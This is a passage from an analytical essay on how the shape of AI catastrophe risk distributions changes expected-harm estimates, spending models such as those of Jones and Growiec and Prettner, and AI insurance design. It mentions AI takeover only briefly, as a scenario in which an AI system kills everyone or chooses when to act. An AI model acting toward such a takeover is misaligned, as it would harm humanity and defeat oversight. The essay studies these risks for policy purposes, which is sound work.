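The tournament's figures fit both a continuous distribution and one with a gap exactly. In the first, the ratio rule holds throughout, disasters come in every size, and the chance of more than 4 billion deaths is 4.6%. In the second, the 9% consists entirely of engineered pandemics that kill between 800 million and 1 billion people, and the 3% consists of takeovers that kill everyone. No disaster then kills between 1 billion and 8 billion people, and the chance of more than 4 billion deaths is 3%.

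A third question, about 4 billion deaths, could in principle separate these two. But the answers would have to be accurate to within about a percentage point, and the experts and superforecasters disagree by almost ten points about the chance of a catastrophe. A question about 1 million deaths would be more useful for detecting a gap because it would cover a much wider range of sizes.

The Delphi study seems to supply that missing point. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournament estimates of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as 800 million deaths. Their own panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by the same year, with a threshold of 1 million deaths. A power law through both points has an α between 0.62 and 1.15. An uncapped distribution would have an infinite mean only at the lower end of that range.

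The range is wide, and the calculation behind it is invalid because the two figures measure different things. The Delphi figure includes financial and political harm that kills nobody. If only a quarter of it concerned deaths, α would fall to between 0.41 and 0.94. The Delphi figure also covers only one of 24 overlapping risks, whereas the tournament questions covered AI as a whole.

The panels also differ. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. If the first point comes from a worried panel and the second from a sceptical one, the curve between them will look steeper than either group believes it is.

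Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience of a talk at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and small changes in wording, asking for a range instead of an exact number, and two more years of progress in AI may also have contributed to the difference.

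### Medians and averages across experts

The tournament's exponents have a further weakness, which is that they come from ratios of medians. The median for catastrophe may be one person's answer and the median for extinction another's. In this invented example, three experts produce exactly the medians for AI in the tournament:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 12% | 0.1% | 2.08 |
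| Expert 2 | 4% | 3% | 0.12 |
| Expert 3 | 40% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Median of each column | 12% | 3% | 0.60 |
| Mean of each column | 18.7% | 11.0% | 0.23 |

None of the three experts believes α is near 0.60. Expert 1 thinks people would almost always survive an AI catastrophe, and the other two think they usually wouldn't. The means are consistent with each other, because averaging the experts' whole distributions gives a valid probability distribution. But a few people with very high estimates can raise the means a lot. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate for extinction or disempowerment was more than three times the median.

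Averaging can also produce a bimodal distribution when no individual expert's distribution is bimodal. Suppose half of a panel expects AI to kill between 1,000 and 100,000 people this century, and the other half expects it to kill everyone. Each expert's distribution has a single peak, but the average has two, with nothing in between. Someone who trusts both halves equally should accept that average as their own view. But it isn't evidence that experts believe in a threshold, because the gap comes entirely from their disagreement.

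Averaging can also make harm look graded when no expert thinks it is. Suppose four experts each see a 96% chance of no deaths and a 4% chance of a disaster of one particular size, but they disagree on the size: 10 million deaths, 100 million, 1 billion or 8 billion. Each believes there is a large gap between no harm and disaster. On average, however, they give a 4% chance of at least 10 million deaths, 3% of at least 100 million, 2% of at least 1 billion and 1% of extinction.

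Both problems could affect the Delphi results. The published figures are averages, and Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. An average of 21.5% might come from a panel in which most people said about 20%, or from one in which a third said 60% and the rest said 2%. Some experts must have assigned probability to the middle levels, but the experts who expect moderate harm may not be the ones who expect catastrophe.

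AI Impacts found in 2023 that few researchers were confidently optimistic or pessimistic about the long-run value of AI, and that those with high hopes often had serious fears as well. Many individuals therefore gave some probability to both ends of the scale, so the spread of estimates on this question is not only a division between two camps. It is harder to tell whether these researchers also consider intermediate outcomes unlikely, because nobody has defined how far apart "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" are.

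Agreement can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among researchers. The paper cautions that the answers are not independent, since the models have probably learned from published expert surveys.

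A better survey would ask the same people for the chance that AI causes more than 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 4 billion deaths by a given date, and for the chance of extinction. It would also ask about loss of control separately and publish each person's answers, so that readers could plot each person's probabilities against the death tolls. If most of these curves were nearly flat between 1 million and 4 billion deaths, the experts would believe in a gap between smaller and larger death tolls. If most curves fell steadily but at very different heights, the experts would agree that harm is continuous but disagree about how dangerous AI is.

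## How does the shape change expected-value calculations?

Economists usually compare policies with uncertain results by their expected harm. Distributions A and B, the invented all-or-nothing and graded cases, both have about 80 million expected deaths, so a planner who looked only at that figure would treat them alike. But the best precautions often differ between the two, and errors in the assumptions affect them very differently.

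### Deriving the two totals

Under A, the only loss to count is the death of all 8 billion people. A 1% chance of that gives 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths.

Under B the mean is the area under the exceedance curve, from zero up to the cap at 8 billion. B counts tolls of 1 million or less as no deaths, so the curve is flat at 45% over the first million, and the area there is 0.45 million. Above 1 million, integrating the power law gives:

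Area = q × x₀ × (R − 1) ÷ (1 − α), where R = (h / x₀)^(1−α)

q is the 45% chance of exceeding the starting size x₀, which is 1 million, and h is the cap. With α = 0.5, R is the square root of 8,000, or 89.4. The area is 0.45 million × 88.4 ÷ 0.5 = 79.6 million, and adding the first 0.45 million gives a total of 80 million.

The part that comes from extinction is its probability multiplied by the cap. This simplifies to q × x₀ × R, or 40 million. Dividing by the total gives:

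Extinction's share = (1 − α) × R ÷ (R − α)

When α is below 1, R grows without limit as the cap rises, so 1 − α is a good approximation of extinction's share when the cap is high. For B, the exact share is 50.3%. The approximation is worse when α is near 1. With α = 0.9 and the same cap, the approximation gives 10%, but the exact share is 16%.

Most of the other half of B's expected deaths comes from disasters that kill more than 1 billion people but not everyone, which contribute 26 million expected deaths. Disasters that kill between 1 million and 10 million people are far more likely, with a probability of 31%, but add only about 1 million.

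### Comparing precautions

The table shows how many expected deaths remain after each of four hypothetical precautions.

| Precaution | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 million | 80 million |
| Halve the chance of every disaster | 40 million | 40 million |
| Halve the chance of extinction only | 40 million | 60 million |
| Limit any disaster to 800 million deaths | 8 million | 25 million |
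| Prevent all disasters below 100 million deaths | 80 million | 76 million |

Halving the chance of disasters of every size halves the total expected harm, whatever the shape of the distribution. A planner who could only reduce the chance of disasters by the same proportion at every size would therefore not need to know whether A or B was right.

Limiting the death toll to 800 million cuts A's total by 90%, because every disaster under A would otherwise kill ten times as many. It cuts B's total by about 69%, since most disasters under B would not have reached the limit. Food stocks and isolated refuges might limit deaths in this way after an engineered pandemic. They would probably do less against an AI system that was trying to kill the survivors, so the measure that looks best for A may be least feasible in the kind of disaster A describes.

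A measure that prevented every disaster with fewer than 100 million deaths would do nothing under A, which has no such disasters. Under B, it would eliminate nine tenths of the disasters that kill more than 1 million people, but only 5% of expected deaths. The historical record would therefore improve much more than the expected toll. This assumes that the measure has no effect on larger disasters. A measure that contained disasters early would also stop some from growing larger.

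The shape can also change which policy is better. Suppose a government must choose between a measure that halves the chance of extinction and one that cuts the chance of every disaster by 40%. The first leaves 40 million expected deaths under A and 60 million under B. The second leaves 48 million under both, so the first is better only if harm is all-or-nothing.

### Errors in the assumptions

A's expected deaths are proportional to a single uncertain number, the chance of extinction. If that chance is 1.1% instead of 1%, expected deaths are 10% higher.

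B's total depends on α in a much less obvious way. In the next table, only α changes, and the chance of more than 1 million deaths stays at 45%.

| α | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2% | 164 million |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 80 million |
| 0.6 | 0.20% | 40 million |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 21 million |

Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the chance of extinction by about 59% and expected deaths by half. Historical data rarely allow such a precise estimate of α. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for past epidemics, plus or minus one standard error, runs from about 0.47 to 0.91. As α rises across that range, B's expected deaths would fall from 99 million to 7 million.

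The result is so sensitive because the power law extends from 1 million deaths to 8 billion, and a small error in the exponent compounds over that whole range. If we instead hold fixed the 1.6% chance of more than 800 million deaths, the same change in α lowers the chance of extinction by only 21%. Better evidence about disasters of that size would therefore help to estimate the chance of extinction, provided that one power law covers both.

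### Uncertainty about the probability of doom

People are also very uncertain about the probability in A. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, tries to deal with this. It adapts Carlsmith's chain of premises and uses estimates from 42 people interested in AI risk, who gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that somebody builds human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI system causes an existential catastrophe. The average answer to a direct question about this risk was 23.2%.

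The essay then treats the spread of answers as uncertainty about the true values. A simulation picks a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the resulting probabilities are below 3%, but around one in twenty is 50% or more. The essay concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and gives 1.6% as its best single estimate.

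One low answer affects the product far more than one high answer can. Six steps at 60% each give an overall probability of 4.7%. Changing one step to 5% lowers it to 0.4%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. The low results therefore do follow from multiplying uncertain numbers, and they help explain why estimates of the overall probability vary so much.

But the 1.6% is the wrong number for calculating expected harm. For a single all-or-nothing event with loss L and an uncertain probability p:

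Expected harm = average of (p × L) = L × (average of p)

Only the ordinary average of p matters for expected deaths. The essay's 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*, which averages the logarithms of the odds and so gives much more weight to very low probabilities. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 1.6%. Among 1,000 such worlds, half of each kind, a catastrophe would occur in about 100, so the correct probability for calculating expected deaths is 10%.

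The ordinary average of the essay's 5,000 simulated probabilities is about 9.6%. If every catastrophe killed everyone, a 9.6% probability would mean about 770 million expected deaths, compared with about 130 million at 1.6%.

Even the 9.6% depends on treating the six answers as independent. People who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, and mixing their answers with those of optimists removes this correlation. Suppose one person answers 30% to every step and another answers 90%. Multiplying each person's six answers gives 0.07% and 53%, which average 27%. Picking each step at random from either person gives an average of 4.7%. In the survey, keeping each respondent's answers together raises the average from 9.6% to about 17%.

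The spread in p can still matter for decisions. In the example with risks of 0.1% and 19.9%, suppose a safety programme would halve the risk but is worth its cost only if it removes at least one percentage point. It would remove five points on average, so a government that knew nothing more should pay for it. If research could first show which risk was true, the government could save the money in the low-risk case. The essay is right to recommend such research.

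The spread also affects repeated risks. If ten AI systems in turn each carry a known 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 0.1% for every system or 19.9% for every system, the chance is only 45%, because most of the danger is concentrated in the 19.9% case.

Uncertainty about α, by contrast, changes expected harm even for a single event. If α is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the average is still 0.5, but expected deaths under B rise from 80 million to 102 million, and the chance of extinction rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. If α is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, expected deaths reach 184 million. Expected deaths rise because lowering α adds more deaths than raising it by the same amount removes. Uncertainty about the scale parameter has a similar effect in the dismal theorem.

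### Yes-or-no forecasts and graded losses

Many forecasts about AI answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI disaster will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) argues that someone can be good at such binary forecasts and still bad at judging how much they stand to gain or lose.

Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but has bet on a fall. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall. A rise is more likely, but the average change is a fall of 2.3%, so both the prediction and the bet are sensible.

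For disasters, the expected harm from events above some size K is the product of two quantities:

Expected harm above K = P(X > K) × average size of events above K

A binary forecast gives only the probability that harm will exceed a threshold K, not the average harm if it does. With a thin tail, that probability may be enough, because events that exceed K usually exceed it by little. With a heavy tail, the average harm above K can be enormous and very hard to estimate.

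Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 4.5% chance of more than 100 million deaths. If tolls above that level follow an exponential distribution and exceed it by 10 million on average, such disasters account for about 5 million expected deaths. Under B, which gives the same 4.5% chance, such disasters kill 1.7 billion people on average and account for 76 million expected deaths. The forecaster's record on whether tolls exceed 100 million would not show which distribution is right.

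Whether the argument applies to a stated probability of doom depends on what "doom" means. If doom means that everyone dies, and the only alternative is that nobody does, the size of the loss is fixed, so expected deaths are the probability multiplied by 8 billion. The binary forecast is enough to calculate them. People who accept the starkest takeover argument can therefore reasonably concentrate on the probability.

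If harm is graded, that probability leaves out much of the expected harm. Someone who knew only B's 0.5% chance of extinction would calculate 40 million expected deaths and miss the other 40 million. A broad definition of doom, such as the one in the AI Impacts surveys, creates another problem by grouping losses of very different sizes under one probability.

Taleb also says that errors in the underlying model affect binary forecasts much less than they affect estimates of loss. This is true of B for moderate thresholds. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the chance of more than 10 million deaths by 21%, but expected deaths by 50%. The same change lowers the probability of extinction by 59%, which is more than the fall in expected deaths. Extinction forecasts are less robust than ordinary yes-or-no forecasts because they concern the far end of the curve.

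### Jones on spending to reduce the risk

Economists who study AI catastrophe mostly treat it as all-or-nothing. Like Weitzman, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values preventing one death at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head.

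In his model, society spends part of its GDP on safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, a catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen, and the risk never returns. The baseline assumptions are:

- The risk is 1% without any spending.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- People value only their own lives and give no weight to future generations.

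Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including a risk from 0 to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65% of them, and the best level averaged 8.1%. In 33% of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, typically because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

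The selfish version of the result hardly depends on the model having only two outcomes. A person who cares only about their own survival faces the same danger from a 1% chance that everyone dies as from a disaster certain to kill a random 1% of people. Jones compares AI with Covid, which killed about 0.3% of Americans and led the country to give up about 4% of GDP. A and B both kill 1% of humanity on average, so such a person would value removing either risk equally. The best level of spending could still differ, because the shape of the distribution affects how many deaths a given precaution prevents.

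The shape matters more when the calculation includes future generations. In one case Jones considers, counting their lives triples the loss from extinction, which raises spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Under B, only half of the expected deaths come from extinction, so the expected loss would double instead of tripling. With the same assumptions about effectiveness, his equation would then give spending of 23.2% of GDP.

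The absolute figures in this March 2025 draft are probably too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, but by the draft's estimate, eliminating all removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years. If both are measured in years, the baseline case justifies no spending unless the risk is above about 2.4%. With a 1% risk and the added value for future generations, the equation gives 2.7% of GDP under A and nothing under B. The claim that most scenarios justify at least 1% of GDP therefore needs rechecking, and the choice of shape may matter more than the draft suggests.

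### Growiec and Prettner on tolerable risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. With one, either the AI system serves human interests and growth rises to as much as 40% a year, or it kills everyone at once and utility falls to zero. The highest tolerable probability of extinction is:

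p = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

W₀ is total welfare without a takeover, and W₁ is total welfare after a successful takeover. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, the risk the planner would accept depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner would accept a risk of about 45% if risk aversion is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and 0.001% if it is 2. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic.

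When risk aversion is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however wealthy people become. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. With risk aversion of 1.5, they are already at 99.5% of the ceiling, so even instant, unlimited wealth couldn't justify a risk above about 0.4%. If people consume only 100 times the minimum, the same formula gives a tolerable risk of about 6% instead of 0.28%. The 0.28% figure therefore depends as much on how the model defines bare survival as on the danger of AI.

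Growiec and Prettner also study catastrophes that come later. With risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. In other scenarios, the danger rises gradually as the economy grows. These scenarios spread the risk over time, but the size of the harm stays the same because the catastrophe kills everyone whenever it arrives.

Their model would also give partial economic harm very little weight. With risk aversion of 1.5, permanently losing 90% of today's consumption would reduce utility by about 1%, the same as a 1% chance of immediate extinction. But if the planner counted the death of a tenth of humanity as a tenth of the loss from extinction, the 0.28% limit would allow about 22 million expected deaths, and both A and B would exceed it.

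With risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their calculation shows how valuable it would be to eliminate the risk, but not how much a given amount of spending would reduce it. Jones tries to model that reduction.

*The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) lists better tools for policy on heavy-tailed catastrophic risks among the tasks for economists. Neither of these models provides such tools, because neither assigns any probability to a disaster that kills some people but not everyone.

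### Risk aversion and future generations

Each death counts equally in expected deaths, whether it occurs in a small disaster or a large one. A planner who is averse to large disasters might instead treat one that kills twice as many people as four times as bad. If badness grows with the k-th power of the death toll, extinction's share of the expected badness under B is about 1 − α/k. Increasing k from 1 to 2 raises this share from one half to three quarters. A is then about 50% worse than B, although their expected deaths are equal.

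Valuing future generations has a stronger effect. Suppose extinction would also prevent 1 trillion future lives, and the planner counts each of them as much as a life today. The expected loss is then about 10 billion lives under A and 5 billion under B. Extinction accounts for 99% of B's total, so the smaller disasters hardly matter, and A is twice as bad as B because extinction is twice as likely under A. Maxipok's focus on preventing existential catastrophe works best in this case.

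Counting future lives also changes the ranking of precautions. A refuge that would keep 10,000 people alive through any disaster would save only about 100 expected lives under A and 50 under B, so it looks almost worthless if only those lives count. But if the survivors could rebuild civilisation, the refuge would prevent nearly all of the expected loss of future lives.

Smaller disasters regain much of their importance if humanity might not recover from them. B gives a 4% chance of a disaster that kills more than 100 million people but not everyone. If one in ten of these disasters led to permanent collapse, they would add 0.4 percentage points to the 0.5% chance of extinction, and almost half the danger to the long-run future would come from the middle of the distribution.

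## How does the shape change what insurance can do?

A planner can compare options by expected harm, but an insurer must also be able to pay claims in the worst year. So two distributions with the same expected loss can differ greatly in how much of that loss insurers can cover.

### How an insurer prices a layer

Insurers usually divide large risks into layers. An *insurance layer* is the part of a loss, between a lower and an upper amount, that one insurer or government agrees to pay. An insurer that covers the layer from $1 billion to $2 billion pays nothing for a loss of $900 million, $500 million for a loss of $1.5 billion, and $1 billion for any loss of $2 billion or more.

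The expected payment on a layer of insurance is the area under the exceedance curve between the losses where the layer starts and ends. If the annual chance of exceeding a loss falls steadily from 1.2% at $1 billion to 0.8% at $2 billion, the curve's average height over that layer is 1%. The expected payment is then 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million a year.

The premium also has to cover the cost of capital. In most years the insurer pays nothing, but it needs $1 billion available in case it has to pay in full. Investors who provide this money could lose all of it, so they want a higher return than a safe investment would earn. If they want 6% a year more, the capital costs $60 million a year, six times the expected payment. Before expenses, the premium is then about $70 million, or 7% of the most the insurer could pay. Insurers can lower this cost by using the same capital to back many risks,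 provided that few of them cause losses in the same year.

Insurers protect themselves with *limits*, which cap the payment, and *exclusions*, which rule out losses from particular causes, such as war. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that cyber policies typically cost between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a policy for catastrophic AI risks with a limit of up to a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of that limit. He expects insurers to stop offering cover much above $500 million.

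### When pooling works and when it fails

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million, and the losses are independent. An insurer that covers all of them should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $1 billion. Claims would exceed $1.3 billion less than once in 500 years. Each firm's loss is all-or-nothing, but the total is predictable enough to insure, as it is with house fires.

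Now suppose the 1% chance comes from a single defect in an AI model that all the firms use. Expected claims are still $1 billion a year. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody claims, and in the remaining year everyone does, at a cost of $100 billion. Insuring more firms that use the model only increases that cost.

Even weak links between losses matter in a large pool. If the losses of any two of the 10,000 firms have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of total claims rises from about $100 million to about $1 billion. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, call such weak links *micro-correlations* and discuss them together with fat tails and *tail dependence*, the tendency of extreme losses to happen at the same time. AI firms also have strong links. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

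Very heavy tails can defeat pooling even if losses are completely independent. The clearest case is a *stable* distribution, for which the sum of several independent losses has the same shape as one loss on a larger scale. With a tail exponent of α below 1, the sum of n losses has the same distribution as n^(1/α) times a single loss. Dividing by n gives the average:

Average of n losses ~ n^(1/α − 1) × one loss

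With α = 0.5, the average of n losses has the same distribution as n times a single loss. If 100 insurers each hold one such risk and agree to share all 100 equally, each insurer's share is distributed like 100 times its original loss. By contrast, the average of 100 independent, normally distributed losses has only a tenth of the standard deviation of a single loss.

Real losses have a cap, so pooling helps once the pool is large enough. Suppose losses follow a power law with α = 0.5 from $1 million up to a cap of $1 trillion. Without the cap, about one in 1,000 losses would exceed $1 trillion. The cap therefore makes little difference when there are far fewer than 1,000 independent risks, and pooling them can leave each insurer more exposed. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) argues that an uncapped heavy tail can be a reasonable approximation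 when there are few risks relative to the range of possible losses. Frontier AI meets this condition because only a handful of companies develop it.

Insurers may then refuse to offer cover that they could all afford to provide together. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden show in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* how this can happen when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have *limited liability*, meaning that their owners can't lose more than they invested. Joining a small pool may leave an insurer worse off than staying out, even if a very large pool would leave it better off, so no insurer wants to be among the first to join. A central agency might get them to join at the same time.

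Insurers can also cover heavy-tailed risks by limiting what each policy pays. An insurer that pays at most $50 million per customer faces no heavy tail, however large the customer's loss. Cyber losses have some of the heaviest tails that researchers have measured, yet Trout finds that cyber insurance is generally profitable. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but American cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4% of their premiums. Trout attributes the profitability partly to careful limits and exclusions, which leave the largest losses with customers and governments.

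### A layered example

Two invented distributions of yearly losses from one AI developer's systems show how the shape affects each layer of coverage. In both, the largest possible loss is $100 trillion, and the developer pays the first $1 billion of any loss. Private insurers pay the part between $1 billion and $20 billion, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. The government pays the next part, up to $1 trillion, and nobody covers the rest.

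The graded distribution has a 10% chance of a loss above $1 billion, and losses above that level follow a power law with α = 0.5 up to the cap. The bimodal distribution has a 0.063% chance of a $100 trillion loss, and otherwise losses stay below $1 billion. The expected loss above the developer's share is $63 billion a year in both cases.

| Layer | Chance of reaching it (graded) | Expected loss (graded) | Chance of reaching it (bimodal) | Expected loss (bimodal) |
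|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, $1 billion to $20 billion | 10% | $690 million | 0.063% | $12 million |
| Government, $20 billion to $1 trillion | 2.2% | $5.4 billion | 0.063% | $620 million |
| Uninsured, above $1 trillion | 0.32% | $57 billion | 0.063% | $62 billion |

The two insured layers cover about 10% of the expected loss under the graded distribution and 1% under the bimodal one. The 10% understates how useful insurance is in the graded case, because 78% of the losses above $1 billion stay below $20 billion, and the developer and its private insurers could compensate the victims of those losses in full. Under the bimodal distribution, the private insurers would pay $19 billion towards a $100 trillion loss, or about 0.02% of it.

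### What can people learn from premiums?

Supporters of AI insurance hope that premiums will show which systems are dangerous and give developers a reason to make them safer. Their success depends on how much of the danger falls within the range of losses that insurance covers.

If private insurers in the example hold the full $19 billion in capital and pay investors an extra 6% a year for it, the capital costs $1.14 billion a year. Before expenses, the annual premium is about $1.8 billion under the graded distribution and $1.2 billion under the bimodal one. Expected payments are 58 times higher in the graded case, but the premium is only about 60% higher because most of the premium in both cases covers the cost of capital.

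If the chance of every loss above $1 billion doubles, the premium rises by 38% under the graded distribution, enough for a developer to notice. Under the bimodal distribution, the premium rises by 1%, even though the expected loss rises by $63 billion a year.

The premium might not even reflect the original danger. A $100 trillion catastrophe would probably bankrupt an insurer through its other policies and investments, even if it had never insured AI. Because of limited liability, its owners would lose no more if it had. They would therefore have little reason to charge for the risk of such a catastrophe, so a low premium would not be evidence that the catastrophe was unlikely.

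Premiums also don't reflect how large losses above the limit could be. If the graded distribution stopped at $20 billion instead of continuing to $100 trillion, private insurers would charge the same premiums. They therefore have little incentive to prevent larger losses. Under the graded distribution, a precaution that halved the chance of losses above $1 trillion would reduce society's expected losses by $30 billion a year, but private insurers' expected losses by only $30 million.

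### Current cover for AI

Many insurers cover AI losses without intending to. A general liability or cyber policy can cover damage an AI system causes even if the policy never mentions AI. Insurers call this *silent coverage*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

Insurers have begun to remove AI coverage from existing policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and other large insurers filed their own exclusions, and American regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings. A few specialist firms now sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures such as false outputs and leaked data. By mid-2026, the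 highest limits on these policies were about $50 million.

These policies cover the lower end of a graded distribution. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses that start with the supplier of the underlying model, since one defect could cause claims from thousands of customers. Insurers would then keep the losses that pool well and leave the rest to customers. The exclusion would also be hard to enforce, because without detailed technical records nobody may be able to tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused a failure.

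*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI threats by whether insurance policies cover them explicitly, cover them silently or exclude them. Its tests of insurability include whether losses happen at random, whether they have a maximum size, and whether insurer and customer could agree on a premium. An AI takeover would fail all three, because the system would choose when to act, the loss would have no clear maximum in money, and no premium would make sense.

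*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic about ordinary failures. It argues that insurers could offer explicit cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and testing, though it says nobody can insure against extinction. Many of its authors have a commercial interest in such cover. Cristian Trout, the corresponding author, and three others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and several more work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the broker Aon. The authors also include academics and employees of AI companies. AIUC also produced the estimate that inadequate insurance could cost the United States $200 billion in output over a decade.

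One of its warnings, that insurers might suddenly withdraw from AI after a catastrophe, applies only if medium-sized disasters can happen. Such a withdrawal is part of the reason a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output. Insurers reacted similarly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which caused $32.5 billion of insured losses. They had included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and afterwards they excluded it or raised prices steeply. Trout notes that Chicago's O'Hare Airport ended up paying more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. If harm from AI were all-or-nothing, insurers could not react this way, because a disaster would leave no functioning insurance market.

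### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring a technology with a heavy tail. American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not offer enough. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, made clear who was liable and promised government help with larger losses. Today private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

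Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, regards this system as a success that lawmakers could adapt to AI. He argues that if the law assigns liability clearly and requires insurance, insurers will study the risk and push their customers to reduce it, although they can't fully replace regulators. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers the first layer, inspects each plant and adjusts the plant's premium based on the results.

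Some evidence suggests that insurers produce useful risk estimates. A 1981 study used premiums to infer that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had put the rate at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. At the insurers' rate, a country with 100 reactors would have a serious accident about every four years, so experience could soon show which estimate was closer.

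The precedent is less reassuring about the largest losses. Premiums gave information about how often reactor cores suffer damage, but not about how bad the worst release could be, because insurers' payments were capped. That cap has hardly grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Unlike reactor operators, who run a hundred similar machines for decades, AI developers run a few systems that change every few months.

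In his 2025 paper, Trout proposes that governments require the leading AI developers to insure against specific catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or with biological weapons. Coverage limits would be at least $2 billion, and insurers could not exclude these risks. Developers could not use *captives*, which are insurers that they own. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse, he hopes developers would form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could make insurers form a joint pool. He thinks a broader requirement, with limits of about $100 million, would achieve little because insurers would offer limited cover and wait to learn about the risk from claims.

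A limit of $2 billion spares developers much of the cost of a larger disaster. Trout thinks this matters little if the limit is high enough, because beyond some level of damage a higher liability wouldn't make companies much more careful. But that argument holds only if a $2 trillion failure would have the same causes as a $2 billion one. If the largest losses come only from a takeover, a developer could do everything its insurer asked without reducing most of the expected harm.

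### Governments as insurers of last resort

Governments can cover much larger losses than private insurers can, because they can tax and borrow. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, proposes that a government insure AI developers against losses too large for the private market and charge them fees according to the risk. The government would set the fees using surveys of experts, including the developers, instead of past claims. The fees would put a price on the upper part of the distribution, where private premiums give no information, but that price would be only as accurate as the experts' estimates.

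*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the objection that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Such compensation could also encourage recklessness and weaker regulation. Existing schemes suggest that the effects depend on design. The American terrorism-risk programme is a straight subsidy, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that it has made the companies it covers less careful. By contrast, the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a small net profit.

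In the layered example, the government would need to charge at least $5.4 billion a year under the graded distribution and $620 million under the bimodal one to cover its expected payments. Neither fee would account for the larger expected losses above $1 trillion. A government could charge for those too, but the extra charge would be a tax on risk, because the government couldn't provide cover for those losses.

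### Charging for losses that nobody can compensate

No payout can compensate for extinction, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, because nobody would be left to make or receive it. A thinner tail might make extinction less likely, and a government might cover every smaller disaster, but extinction would still be uninsurable. If people survived but permanently lost control of the world, money could not restore it either.

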